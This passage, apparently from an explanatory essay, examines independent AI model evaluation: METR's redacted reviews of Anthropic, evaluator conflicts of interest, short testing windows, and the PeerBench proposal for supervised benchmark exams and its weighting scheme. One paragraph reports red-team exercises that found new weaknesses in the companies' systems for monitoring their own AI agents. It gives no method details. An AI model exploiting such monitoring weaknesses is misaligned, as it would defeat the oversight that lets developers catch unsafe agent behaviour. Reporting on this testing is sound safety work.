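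Those data are mostly missing from the published reports. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose this and to publish its overall conclusions. In a statement reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Six months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, had stated that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

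In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions: the information was commercially sensitive, and it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off. The safety reason is plausible, because a description of what speeds up research could help other developers speed up theirs. It also suited a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much was removed for each reason.

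The public data on whether AI progress is accelerating are ambiguous. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is much clearer in unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. METR warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement. It was also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so another team might interpret it differently. Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing its methods by giving a second team the same access and letting it work separately.

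The reviews may already have had some effect. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on Cotra's reading, Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The company had already planned to publish its own analysis, so it might have reached this conclusion without METR.

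### How independent are the evaluators?

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them in other ways. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

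The consulting firm Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside the company with access like employees have. Accenture was already working with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. The companies' press releases did not mention the conflict. Evaluators with good access can therefore be less independent, since the firms that a developer trusts with its secrets may be those with the most to lose by offending it.

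Evaluators also have little power to refuse bad terms. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days to evaluate its Astra model, but gave it four. The voluntary standard AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers often share one connection to the model, with a usage cap that prevents large tests.

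A short test can do more harm than no test if the company advertises the review and readers assume it was thorough. AEF-1 makes this less likely by asking evaluators to disclose the conditions they worked under. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a law that requires outside evaluations and sets how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act only recommends such evaluations for large developers.

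Voluntary promises may not quickly give outside evaluators deeper access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the company's pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about dangers from AI. The same organization can therefore seem too friendly to AI companies to some readers and too alarmed about AI to others. The field has only a few dozen organizations, and few people have the necessary skills without ties to either side. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people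 they assess.

Reviewers with ties to a company can still be right, and these reviewers have reported unwelcome results. METR lists exercises at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October in which staff spent three weeks attacking each company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found new weaknesses in both systems. These findings are good evidence that reviewers will criticize a company that gives them access, but the findings can't show what reviewers left out.

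### One supervised examination for every model

Wohnig and colleagues think goodwill will never be enough. They compare AI evaluation with university entrance exams, which have secret questions and supervisors. They propose a single system for testing all models under common rules. Models would run in identical sealed environments, and the organizers would publish each question after retiring it.

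In the PeerBench prototype, a contributor writes a private test and its scoring program, and registers a hash of both. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so the contributor can't swap questions later without being detected. The contributor then runs the registered models on the test. At least three reviewers see random parts of the test and rate it from −1 to 2. When the test is retired, PeerBench publishes the questions, answers and reviews, and anyone can check them against the hash.

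A model's score is a weighted average of its results. The weight of each test depends on its quality rating q and its contributor's reputation ρ:

w = max{0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)}

Established contributors can get poor tests counted. A test that reviewers rate −0.5 still has a weight of 0.25 if its contributor has a reputation of 200 (−0.35 + 0.6). An excellent test (q = 2) by a newcomer with no reputation has a weight of 1.4. Wohnig and colleagues say the weighting formula is open to change.

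The PeerBench prototype also can't treat all models equally. If it tests each model on arrival, later models may come from companies that have already seen some of the questions. If it tests all models together on fresh questions, developers have to wait, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare. PeerBench mainly tests models as they arrive, so a new model's initial score is provisional.

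The main objection to a unified system is that a mistake in it would affect every model at once. Suppose five separate benchmarks each have an 80% chance of correctly picking the better of two models. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. A single examination would have to be right more often than that to be an improvement, so one that was right 90% of the time would be better than any one of the five but worse than the five together.

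That calculation overstates the advantage of separate benchmarks, because their errors are not independent. About four in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused earlier material. If all five benchmarks shared the same faults, their majority would be right only 80% of the time, and one carefully supervised examination could easily do better. The choice depends on how much independence a single examination would lose.

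PeerBench lets many people write tests, but every test would depend on the same server, weighting formula and reputation system. Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings correlate with the consensus, so a reviewer who correctly spots a fault that others missed is penalized. In a dispute like the one over Humanity's Last Exam, this rule would discourage the specialists whose objections mattered most.

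Wohnig and colleagues warn that private benchmarks shift "epistemic authority to the curator", and they propose an examination board with rotating members from several institutions. They also want PeerBench to add a layer of certification to open benchmarks, not replace them. Because the open benchmarks would remain, they could still reveal a mistake in the official test. That check would weaken if regulators or buyers began to accept only the certified score.

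The PeerBench paper cites the bond-rating agency Moody's as an example of credible oversight. But before the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's gave its highest rating to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks that issued them paid for the ratings. Investors relied on those ratings partly because regulations required them to. PeerBench might also charge the developers whose models it tests, so its governors would need an income that did not depend on keeping those developers happy.
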